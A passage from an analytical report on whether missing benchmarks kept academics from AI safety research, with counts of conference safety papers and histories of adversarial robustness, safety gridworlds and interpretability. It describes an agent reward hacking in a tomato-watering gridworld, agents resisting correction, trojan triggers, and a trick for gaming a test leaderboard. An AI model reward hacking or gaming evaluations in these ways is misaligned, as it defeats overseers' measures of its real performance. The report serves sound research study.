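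One study compared the ranking of 32 models on each task in a 19-task image benchmark with their overall ranking. The average correlation was about 0.60, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. At that level, a single task puts about four in five pairs of models in the same order as the whole benchmark. For a few tasks the correlation was negative.

Dehghani and colleagues also argue that benchmarks steer which models people develop. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to judge how two or more pieces of text relate to each other, which suits the Transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and GPT-3. Dehghani's team suggests that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs. The recalculated rankings make this plausible, but they cover only models that already existed, so they can't show what researchers would have built.

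Benchmarks also give researchers the kind of justification that successful papers offer for their work. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable.

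| What the authors presented as desirable, or discussed | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on other data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| A need in society, with some explanation of the connection | 15% |
| Possible harm from the work | 2% |

Authors usually showed that a method performed well by improving on an earlier score, and they chose datasets that allowed the comparison. They seldom criticised those datasets, and the field reused some of them for years or decades. Novelty mostly meant a new method or theorem. A paper on reward hacking in 2017 would have had to argue from a harm that might occur in future systems. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned possible harm, one of them in passing.

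The figures from Birhane and colleagues don't show that performance claims attract citations, because they did not read papers with few citations, which may have given the same reasons. A paper's stated reasons also may not explain why its authors chose the problem, since they wrote them partly to persuade reviewers. The labelling also involved judgement, and when two people labelled the same paper, their agreement on its values was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

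### The case for shared benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt agrees that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and favour large companies. But he thinks critics have to explain why the field advanced so quickly by competing over benchmarks.

Statistical theory gives good reason to expect the practice to fail. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a cheat who knows nothing about them can submit answers and see the score. The cheat submits 100 sets of random answers, and each scores slightly above or below 50 per cent. The cheat reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50, so that all 100 are slightly better than chance, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers score about 53 per cent. With 10,000 random sets they score about 79 per cent, although the cheat has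 learned nothing that would help with new questions.

Honest researchers do something slightly similar when they keep the ideas that raised a published test score and drop the others. Yet Liao and colleagues report that about a decade of reusing the tests distorted scores little or not at all on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, SQuAD and more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Dehghani and colleagues cite one explanation, that a test with many possible answers per question is much harder to exploit by accident.

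Hardt's stronger evidence is that network designs tend to rank the same on different datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Rankings on CIFAR-10 also largely agree with those on ImageNet, so engineers could try designs on CIFAR-10 with little compute and scale up the best. If rankings carry over like this, it matters much less that thousands of papers used the same few datasets.

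The ImageNot result is compatible with the reshuffled rankings that Dehghani and colleagues found, because the two studies changed different things. The ImageNot experiment kept the task of classifying pictures but changed the pictures. Dehghani and colleagues changed the task, for example from recognising an object to judging its distance. A ranking can stay the same when the pictures change but not when the task does. Hardt himself says that the stability of the ImageNet years doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many language tasks.

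One reason is that combined rankings can depend on which other models take part. Suppose a benchmark ranks methods by their average position across three tasks. Method A beats method B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A averages 1.33 and B 1.67. Two weak methods then join. They take the last two places on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average is now 2.0 and B leads with 1.67, although neither method has changed.

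Without an agreed test, researchers can choose, perhaps without noticing, the set-up that favours their own method. Research on recommender systems had no standard way of splitting the data or scoring the results, and Dehghani and colleagues describe a case in which the same methods changed order when researchers used a different measure. Even on Atari games, a popular test in reinforcement learning, comparisons were inconsistent because some papers used 49 games and others 57, and they ended games under different rules.

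Shared scores also help people without a reputation. A student at an obscure university who reaches 94.6 on the animal photographs has the same evidence as a team at Google, and anyone with the test set can check it. Koch and colleagues point out that when a wealthy institution pays to collect and label the data, everyone else is spared the expense. Shared scores help unknown researchers most where reviewers favour famous laboratories, as Tran and colleagues found they did at ICLR. They help less on benchmarks where a good score needs more compute than the student has.

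### Problems that have no dataset

A researcher who takes up an unmeasured problem has no scores to copy, no shared code and no website listing earlier results. Each new user of an established dataset also leaves behind code and baselines that can shorten later projects on it, which would widen the gap in project length assumed in the worked example.

Once someone builds the missing test, others have to use it before the loop can start for the new problem. Koch and colleagues found that researchers used datasets made for a task less than datasets borrowed from other tasks, even though most tasks had more of their own. A first paper on side effects could supply an environment, a score and some simple baselines, but if no second group adopted them, a third would have to start again from nothing.

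Researchers can also start on a new problem by borrowing an existing dataset or test. Those who worked on image generation mostly did so without building datasets of their own, and Amodei and colleagues similarly proposed using Atari games to study oversight. Borrowing works when an existing dataset already contains something close to the right answer. A collection of labelled photographs doesn't record whether a system achieved its designer's real goal, so it is little use for studying reward hacking.

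The argument that this loop kept academics away from safety assumes that people who would otherwise have worked on a problem turned it down because it had no dataset. None of these studies tests that assumption. Koch and colleagues counted papers that used datasets, and they left out the smaller half of the tasks in their catalogue, which would probably have excluded problems such as side effects anyway. They write that benchmarks may let a few institutions shape the research agenda, but that evidence for this is beyond the scope of their paper. Dehghani and colleagues ranked existing models, and Birhane and colleagues read papers that had already succeeded.

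A problem may also lack a dataset because few people care about it, or because the systems that would exhibit it don't exist yet. Amodei and colleagues gave the second explanation for the neglect of side effects and reward hacking. A researcher could test whether datasets attract people to a problem by counting newcomers before and after its first dataset appeared, and comparing the change with similar problems that had no dataset at the time. The test needs this comparison because people often build a dataset when interest in a problem is already rising.

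## How many AI safety papers the main conferences published

The explanations so far, such as reviewers' habits and the pull of popular datasets, rest on the assumption that academics published little AI safety research before about 2021. Several researchers have counted the papers, but their totals differ widely, mainly because they define safety research differently.

### A count of 69,290 papers

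Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, the language conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, and three smaller conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The study excluded CVPR, workshops, and separate datasets and benchmarks tracks. It examined whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities and found no safety paper whose abstract named a Black community, but its yearly totals are useful for other questions too.

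| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences accepted as many safety papers in 2023 as in the previous three years combined. Between 2020 and 2025 the total number of accepted papers nearly tripled, while the number of safety papers rose 38-fold.

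The same conferences published much more research on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020, more than nine for every safety paper, and 1,213 in 2025. Reviewers were evidently willing to accept work on the harms of AI. But about two-thirds of the ethics papers are on fairness or privacy, where researchers can often report a number, so the comparison doesn't show that reviewers were receptive to work on unmeasured problems.

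### How language models sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers because keywords can mislead. "Alignment", for example, may refer to human values or to lining up two images. An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first read every title and abstract and put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Instructed to keep doubtful papers, it kept 3,172 as possible safety papers. A later version of the model then rated how central safety was to each one. Dropping the papers that treated safety as a side note left 2,182.

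To check the labels, they also had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from a different family, label samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, or 0.89 after correcting for chance agreement. They matched less often on whether the concern was central enough to count, at 85 per cent, or 0.46 after the correction.

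One author then read the abstracts on which the models had disagreed. She sided with the original label in 29 of 34 disagreements about how central the concern was, but in only 12 of 30 about whether to keep the paper at all. She would have dropped the other 18. The first pass therefore tended to include too many papers, although the later rating may have removed some of the extra ones. Papers that both models overlooked are harder to detect. The sample contained 200 of the roughly 60,900 papers that the first pass excluded, about one in 300, so a few hundred safety papers could easily have been wrongly rejected without any appearing in the sample.

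*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), which also used language models to count papers, calls the border between safety and neighbouring fields "inherently fuzzy". It does not score papers on their relevance to human extinction and similar risks, because the models judged this badly and even human judgements were sometimes contradictory.

### Whether the definition misses early work

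Silva and Oduro define safety research as work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. They adapted their list of 19 safety topics from research agendas that Anthropic and an international group of scientists published in 2025.

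A list of topics drawn up in 2025 probably fits papers from 2025 better than papers from 2020. Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", only scalable oversight has its own topic on the list. A 2020 paper on teaching a simulated robot to avoid side effects could easily have been classed as general machine learning.

The rule for adversarial robustness has a similar effect. Attacks on language models count as safety, while attacks on image classifiers count as reliability. If a research group attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, its papers would be counted only after the switch, even if its methods and motives stayed the same. Some of the measured growth must come from such switches.

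Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is less exposed to this problem, because Silva and Oduro counted general insights into how models reason as safety even when the models were toys. Interpretability and a few papers on monitoring made up 55.9 per cent of the safety papers in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025, or 19 and 417 papers. They rose from about 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of all accepted papers, so the growth was real, even if the definition exaggerates it.

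### Broader definitions

Dan Hendrycks counted safety-related papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and found about 2 per cent, or some 47 papers. That is nearly three times the 0.7 per cent that Silva and Oduro found across their ten conferences in 2021 and 2022. One would expect a gap of about this size because Hendrycks and colleagues treated robustness and monitoring as main branches of safety. *MLSN #3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, a newsletter issue from around that time, includes a paper comparing how well two kinds of image network handle altered inputs and unfamiliar data. Silva and Oduro would have classed such a paper as reliability.

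Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also used a broad definition. They searched 102,329 conference and workshop papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. The safety terms included "out-of-distribution", "explainability" and "testing", so this filtering was necessary. It left 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. The safety papers made up 2.8 per cent of all the papers searched, close to the 3.1 per cent that Silva and Oduro found over the same years.

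The two totals are similar but mostly consist of different papers. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Their own screening had classed only 27 per cent of these as safety, 31 per cent as reliability, 32 per cent as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. The two classifications matched much more closely on which papers were about ethics.

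The largest figures come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, whose *AI safety* page lists 11,170 safety articles with American authors from 2017 to 2022. That was 36 per cent of the world total, which puts the total at about 31,000. Carnegie Mellon University alone had 675, about four times as many as Silva and Oduro found at all ten conferences from 2020 to 2022. Even so, Georgetown estimated that safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

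In Georgetown's data, only 13 per cent of safety articles had an author from a private company, so under a broad definition of safety, academics and other researchers outside industry wrote most of them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked more closely at broadly defined safety research. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. From about 2,800 candidates they chose 383 whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward or resisting correction. Their search terms included "robust", which favoured the largest group. Still, the problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" found neglected in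 2016 seem to have remained a small part of safety research, even when it is defined generously.

All of these counts miss some work. Safety researchers publish many of their results on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing the subject, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*. That article estimates that perhaps 400 people work on existential risk from AI, including its strategy and governance. By comparison, 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019. Counting the forum posts would raise the total for safety but probably add little to the academic share, since much of this community worked outside universities.

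### Academics in neighbouring fields

Academics may have contributed more to AI safety than these small numbers suggest, if work in neighbouring fields counts. Leech (2020) made this case to the effective altruism movement in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Many of the movement's members had taken up AI safety because so few people worked on it, fewer than 100 by a 2017 estimate. Leech objected that such headcounts left out academics whose work helped with safety but wasn't called safety research.

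He began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied it by the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes current systems safer. CS is the share of capability work that also makes current systems safer. SL is the share of work on current safety that also helps with advanced systems.

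Suppose, with invented inputs, that there are 90,000 researchers, C is 0.80, S is 0.05, CS is 0.05 and SL is 0.10. The relevant share is then 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009, or 810 researchers. Leech assumed that their work was worth 80 per cent less than work aimed directly at the problem, so the 810 are equivalent to 162 direct researchers. A round-up of the movement's own research in 2019 covered about 110 people, so the two groups would be of similar size. But if SL is 0.01, the 162 falls to 16.

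The people who replied to Leech mostly disputed this last step. One argued that the central problems need focused attention and that people working on something else probably wouldn't solve them. He put the movement's share of the valuable work at about 70 per cent. He also noted that Leech's nine academic examples came from two decades, and named two contributions by the movement's researchers from a single year that he himself considered more significant. Another argued that most academic work advances capabilities at least as much as safety, so it doesn't help safety catch up. A third pointed out that nearly every cause benefits from neighbouring research, so this benefit doesn't make safety less neglected than other causes. Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

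His argument can be correct even if academics mostly neglected unmeasured problems. His clearest cases of overlap were robustness and transparency, and he called transparency "a huge academic fad". Academics already had reasons to study both topics, and could have contributed a lot to safety through them while doing little work on side effects or oversight.

### When the rise came

The narrow count puts the end of academic neglect at about 2023, roughly two years later than people often date it. Safety's share of accepted papers rose by about a third of a percentage point a year between 2020 and 2023, then by 2.5 points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025. ICLR's submission deadline falls in the autumn before the conference, so its 2024 papers date from 2023 or earlier. Much of the work behind the 2024 jump was therefore done in 2023, after the public events of late 2022 and early 2023 had drawn attention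 to language models, and in the year that Meta released its LLaMA models.

Broadly defined safety research began to grow much earlier. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications increased from 2016, and Georgetown found that the number of American safety articles grew by 181 per cent between 2017 and 2022. Research on the reliability of existing systems thus expanded throughout the period, while work on the risks of highly capable systems stayed well under 1 per cent of conference papers until 2023.

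Incentives alone can't explain the sudden rise, because they stayed much the same. Students needed lead-author papers in 2024 just as they had in 2020, and reviewers still wanted comparisons. Incentives could, however, have influenced which safety problems the newcomers chose, and the topics of the new papers offer some evidence on this.

### What the new papers studied

Silva and Oduro gave each safety paper one main topic. The table shows the totals for 2020 to 2025.

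| Topic | What the papers study | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work internally | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Getting models to misbehave in order to find weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs altered to fool a model | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 124 | 5.7% |
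| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't fully check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Tests for harmful or unreliable output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Theory of how rational agents behave | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead the people in charge of them | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | 11 | 0.5% |
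| Control | Preventing harm even from an uncooperative model | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Seven other topics | Monitoring, policy, auditing and others | 81 | 3.7% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training together account for 72 per cent of the papers. Work on attacking or constraining models, which includes red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards, rose from about six papers in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, had six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro describe it as having almost disappeared, but only its share of safety papers fell, from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent, because the rest of the field grew.

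Silva and Oduro found that 93.8 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, against 68.5 per cent of ethics papers, while only 1.1 per cent of safety papers studied people. A red-teaming paper, for instance, can report the share of harmful requests that a model answers. An automated metric isn't necessarily a shared benchmark, since a team may invent a score that no one else uses. Still, the growth came in work that produces numerical results, as the incentive explanation predicts. But researchers who study language models usually measure what the models do, whatever their incentives, so the share using automated metrics would probably have been high anyway.

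Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk together account for only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. Silva and Oduro overstate the gap somewhat when they remark that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. Scalable oversight and agent foundations, which account for another 150 papers, also deal with highly capable systems. Because each paper has only one main topic, a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception may count as interpretability. The count also leaves out company reports and preprints, where much work on dangerous capabilities appears. Even with generous allowances for these omissions, the four topics remained tiny while the number of safety papers grew many times over.

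Silva and Oduro did not separate academic authors from those at companies, so even the 34 papers of 2020 may include some with no academic authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six American universities with five AI companies. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it found 1,178 on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The totals add up only if its figures for all generative AI papers leave out the safety papers. On that reading, safety and reliability made up 11.5 per cent of the universities' papers and 15.1 per cent of the companies'. The companies' work attracted far more citations. The definition of safety and reliability is very wide, including product reliability and false statements by chatbots, and the six universities are among the richest in the field.

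### Safety scores that follow general ability

A paper may improve a safety score without making models much safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared language models' results on safety benchmarks with a combined measure of their general ability. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models scored higher.

Suppose a test of truthfulness ranks five models in the same order as a general knowledge exam, with the weakest scoring 42 on truthfulness and the next one 55. A student then finds a training method that raises the weakest model's score to 55. The next model up had already reached 55 with no special attention to truthfulness, so a company that kept improving its models' general ability would have made the same gain anyway. Silva and Oduro cite *Safetywashing* as a reason to keep general gains in reliability out of their safety count.

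A benchmark can still be useful despite a correlation of this kind, because a model that makes fewer false statements is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. Newer models may also have had more of both safety training and general training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if the safety training caused some of the improvement. The correlation matters more for academics choosing a problem. If general progress will raise a score anyway, their own work on it adds less to safety than their results suggest, and a benchmark that attracts many papers may draw them away from problems that greater general ability won't solve.

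## Safety problems with and without benchmarks before 2021

Before 2021, some safety problems had benchmarks and others did not, which makes that period a better test of the benchmark explanation than the years since 2023. Most safety papers since 2023 have reported automated scores, but by then language models had also changed what researchers could study. If missing benchmarks kept academics away from safety problems, academics before 2021 should have concentrated on the problems that had them.

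### Who blames the missing benchmarks

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that machine learning advances through well-defined metrics, and that anyone opening up a new problem should start by defining a good one. They argued that a metric makes a vague problem manageable, lets researchers compare very different methods, and reveals small gains that others can build on. They thought human judgement a poor substitute because it is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and because universities often require ethical approval for studies that involve people. On their account, though, a metric alone won't bring progress, because the problem must also be tractable and researchers must have a reason to work on it.

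A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had complained that researchers accept that safety is important but often can't tell which problems to put first or how to make progress. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, suggests that a lack of concrete problems may be holding back excellent academics who already think the subject is important. One reader proposed that the safety community create "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment" and leave academics to build the system that wins it.

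Hendrycks has spent years building benchmarks, so he may overrate them, but he has also seen how other researchers respond to them. In a workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) described Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games with labels for the morality of a player's actions, and Machiavelli, a larger set with labels for deception, harm to others and the pursuit of power. His group was also preparing tests for reward hacking.

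Other readers of the forum post doubted that anyone could simply supply the missing problems. One pointed out that the field lacked agreed questions and methods because researchers were still looking for the right ones, not because anyone had chosen to leave it that way. Another suspected that anyone who could usefully simplify the alignment problem would already have done the hardest part. If they are right, a problem's difficulty explains both why it has no benchmark and why few academics work on it, and a hastily built benchmark would attract people to an easier problem.

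### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness was by far the most popular benchmarked safety problem. In 2013 a team led by Christian Szegedy found that changes to an image too faint for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of the team's examples, in which a network mistakes a picture of a dog for an ostrich.

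They also give the usual mathematical statement of the problem. If M(I) is the label that a model gives to image I, the attacker looks for a change ρ such that

M(I + ρ) ≠ M(I), with ‖ρ‖ < η.

Here ‖ρ‖ is the size of the change, and η is the largest size allowed. Researchers who design an attack can report the share of images on which it fools the model, while those who design a defence can report robust accuracy, the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack.

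On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT used an attack that repeatedly nudges every value in the direction that most increases the model's error, while keeping it within this limit. They trained a network on images altered in this way, and it labelled about 87 per cent of ordinary test images and about 46 per cent of attacked ones correctly. They published the network and invited others to find stronger attacks on it. By the end of 2020 a DeepMind team using extra training images had raised the share of attacked images labelled correctly to about 66 per cent. A student could therefore enter the area with a small dataset, a known baseline and plenty of room for improvement. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists free software with ready-made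 attacks and defences, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

Researchers wrote thousands of papers on the subject. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, kept an unfiltered list of them, and the list had more than 1,000 entries according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018, last updated in November 2019). Akhtar and colleagues report that over 3,000 papers on attacks and defences, or more than 800 a year, had appeared as preprints since their previous survey, which covered work up to the start of 2018. Silva and Oduro, whose narrow definition of safety excludes attacks on image classifiers, found 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020. Preprints include many papers that no conference accepted, and company researchers wrote some of them, but neither fact comes close to accounting for the gap. Carlini's list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in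 September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, so most of the growth came after 2019.

The order of events fits poorly with the view that a benchmark started this growth. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the papers on attacking and defending AI systems that computer security surveys cite. Both kinds were rare until about 2015. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, a year before Madry's group issued its challenge, and the gap was widest in 2021. The count doesn't show how many papers appeared each year, since survey authors choose what to cite, but it suggests that researchers were already moving into the area before it had a common contest. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences under a fixed set of strong attacks, appeared in 2020, when the area already had well over 1,000 papers.

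Researchers also worked on adversarial robustness before its scores were reliable. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and authors usually chose the attacks for testing their own defences. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, the calculation that shows which small changes to the input would increase the error. A defence can scramble the gradient without making the model any harder to fool. In an invented example, a defended network labels 60 per cent of images correctly under a standard attack, and its authors report that figure. A second team then attacks the network using an approximation of the gradient, and accuracy falls to 5 per cent.

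Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner found this weakness in seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences they examined. Two years later, Carlini and three colleagues, including Madry, spent two months breaking thirteen more (Carlini, 2020, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*). Hundreds of people had entered an area whose results tables often couldn't be trusted. A plausible number was evidently enough to get a paper published, even when the ranking behind it was wrong.

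A better score also didn't mean the problem was close to being solved. The research organisation FAR AI judged in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that adversarial robustness had received a great deal of attention but made only modest progress.

### Scores that drew smaller crowds

Out-of-distribution detection had a score nearly as early. In 2016 Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple baseline that takes the highest probability an image classifier gives to any label as a sign of how familiar the image is. A network trained on animals might give a probability of 99 per cent to "dog" for a picture of a dog, but only 55 per cent to its top label for a picture of a house number.

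The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images get 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.70 and 0.55. The familiar image has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 83 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Researchers could use existing collections for both kinds of image, so they didn't have to build a dataset. A student could try a new detector on a network that somebody else had already trained.

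Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs grew, though far less than research on adversarial robustness. When Hendrycks and Woodside compared the most cited papers in each area in 2022, the leading detection paper had a little over 1,000 citations and the robustness paper had more than 10,000. Researchers discovered neural networks' adversarial weakness only in 2013, so the robustness paper averaged at least 1,100 citations a year. If the leading detection paper was the 2016 baseline, it averaged about 200. Citations to one famous paper are a crude measure of an area's size, but nobody seems to have published a yearly count of detection papers comparable to Carlini's list. Hendrycks and Woodside said that many researchers were working on detection by 2022, but credited this to years of community building. Hendrycks says detection was the first safety problem he worked on, starting about 2017.

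They also estimated that perhaps three times as many people worked on calibration as on out-of-distribution detection, though calibration has an equally simple score. If a well-calibrated model says it is 70 per cent sure about each of 100 images, it is right about roughly 70 of them. Both problems took few resources to study on the same small datasets, so something other than having a benchmark must explain the threefold difference.

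The contrast is sharper within robustness research. Blur, snow and poor lighting are common in the real world and also make image classifiers fail. In 2019 Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released a version of ImageNet with fifteen kinds of corruption like these, each at five levels of severity. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found 53 studies of robustness to ordinary changes of this kind that met its criteria, with the number rising steadily from 2013. Its search included no terms related to attacks, yet nearly half of the papers it excluded were purely about adversarial robustness. The benchmark for ordinary corruption arrived later, which explains some of the difference, but papers on attacks were already more numerous before they had a common benchmark.

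### Toy worlds and simulated robots

Three sets of tests covered problems closer to those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". All three involve reinforcement learning.

DeepMind researchers released AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017. The suite covers eight problems, including side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration, in small grid worlds. Each world has an ordinary reward that the agent sees and a separate performance score that it doesn't. In one, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that appears to be watered. It can water the plants or stand on a square that makes them all look watered, which earns a high reward but a low performance score. The performance score gave reward hacking research the second measure it had lacked, at least for a toy case. The designers tested two well-known learning algorithms, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

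The suite works poorly as a competition, however. An agent that follows its reward in the tomato world is doing what its designer told it to do. A researcher can fix its behaviour by adding a penalty for standing on that square, which would raise the score without teaching researchers anything about other worlds. A useful solution has to work without knowledge of the particular trick, and a table of scores can't show whether researchers used that knowledge. Researchers can't as easily write the answers into a method for an image benchmark, because there are thousands of test images.

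Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, has simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a space with hazards. It reports reward and safety cost separately, and a good method earns reward while keeping the cost under a limit. The Partnership on AI released SafeLife in December. It builds on the Game of Life, a grid in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and measures how much an agent disturbs patterns unrelated to its task.

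Researchers used at least two of the three tests. Safety Gym became a regular test for constrained reinforcement learning, the study of agents that must respect limits while they learn, and a group at Peking University released an updated successor in 2023. That field already had a following before Safety Gym. Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University soon used SafeLife in a paper on side effects that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. Turner had already worked on side effects in small gridworlds, as had researchers at DeepMind. These examples suggest that the new tests mainly helped people who were already interested in the problems.

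Safety Gym and SafeLife also came out too late to show whether a benchmark would draw newcomers. The deadline for the last NeurIPS before 2021 was in June 2020, only about six months after their release, so few academics could have learned the tests, run experiments and written a paper in time, even if many wanted to. Only the Gridworlds had been available long enough. Other researchers cited them and built similar worlds, but no large academic competition formed around them.

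Part of the reason may be that the tests belonged to a smaller field. Computer vision was the largest area of machine learning by total citations. The main language conference collected about a fifth as many citations as CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and the leading robotics conference collected roughly a tenth as many. Reinforcement learning papers also appear at NeurIPS and ICML, so the robotics figure understates the size of that area, but a student who published on safe exploration could still expect a smaller audience than one who published on image classifiers.

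Hendrycks himself doubted that these were the right tests. In comments on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside gridworlds and MuJoCo, the physics simulator on which Safety Gym runs. Defenders of the benchmark explanation can therefore argue that the Gridworlds failed to attract academics because they were a poor benchmark. They have a point, since a toy world may leave out whatever makes a problem matter. But the explanation becomes hard to test if they can call any benchmark that fails to attract researchers a bad one. Adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 was also a simplified problem with unreliable scores, yet it drew thousands of papers.

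### Problems without an agreed score

Interpretability is the strongest evidence against the view that a research area needs a benchmark to grow. It became a large area even though researchers couldn't agree on how to tell a good explanation of a model's behaviour from a bad one. Two of its most widely used methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), came from the University of Washington. LIME explains a single prediction by altering parts of the input and fitting a simple model to how the prediction changes. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input.

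Hendrycks and Woodside, who call this area transparency, gave it their lowest rating for neglect in 2022, the same as adversarial robustness. They noted its large community and generous funding, including tens of millions of dollars from DARPA. Although they consider a metric the first step, they judged that one of the most crowded safety problems had no agreed metric.

They also thought the area had produced little for its size, with few coherent lines of work and a record of missing its own goals. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, are an example. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps could hardly have been explaining what the network had learned. An accepted test of this sort might have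 exposed the weakness years earlier. This suggests that benchmarks help a research community discard methods that don't work, whether or not they help it recruit.

Much of this work had purposes other than AI safety, such as explaining a medical prediction to a doctor. Under their narrow definition, Silva and Oduro counted only 19 interpretability and monitoring papers in 2020, a few of them on monitoring. One reader of the forum post objected that academics had contributed much less than Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. The reader thought the problem was well defined by about 2020. Others replied by citing LIME and SHAP, which address a different question.

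Research on hidden functions, or trojans, also grew without a settled benchmark. An attacker trains a model to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, and a defender tries to find the trigger. Hendrycks and Woodside dated the area to about 2017 and described its benchmarks as still emerging in 2022. By then, researchers had published a body of work on attacks and defences in image recognition and were extending it to language. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that people didn't usually associate the area with safety.

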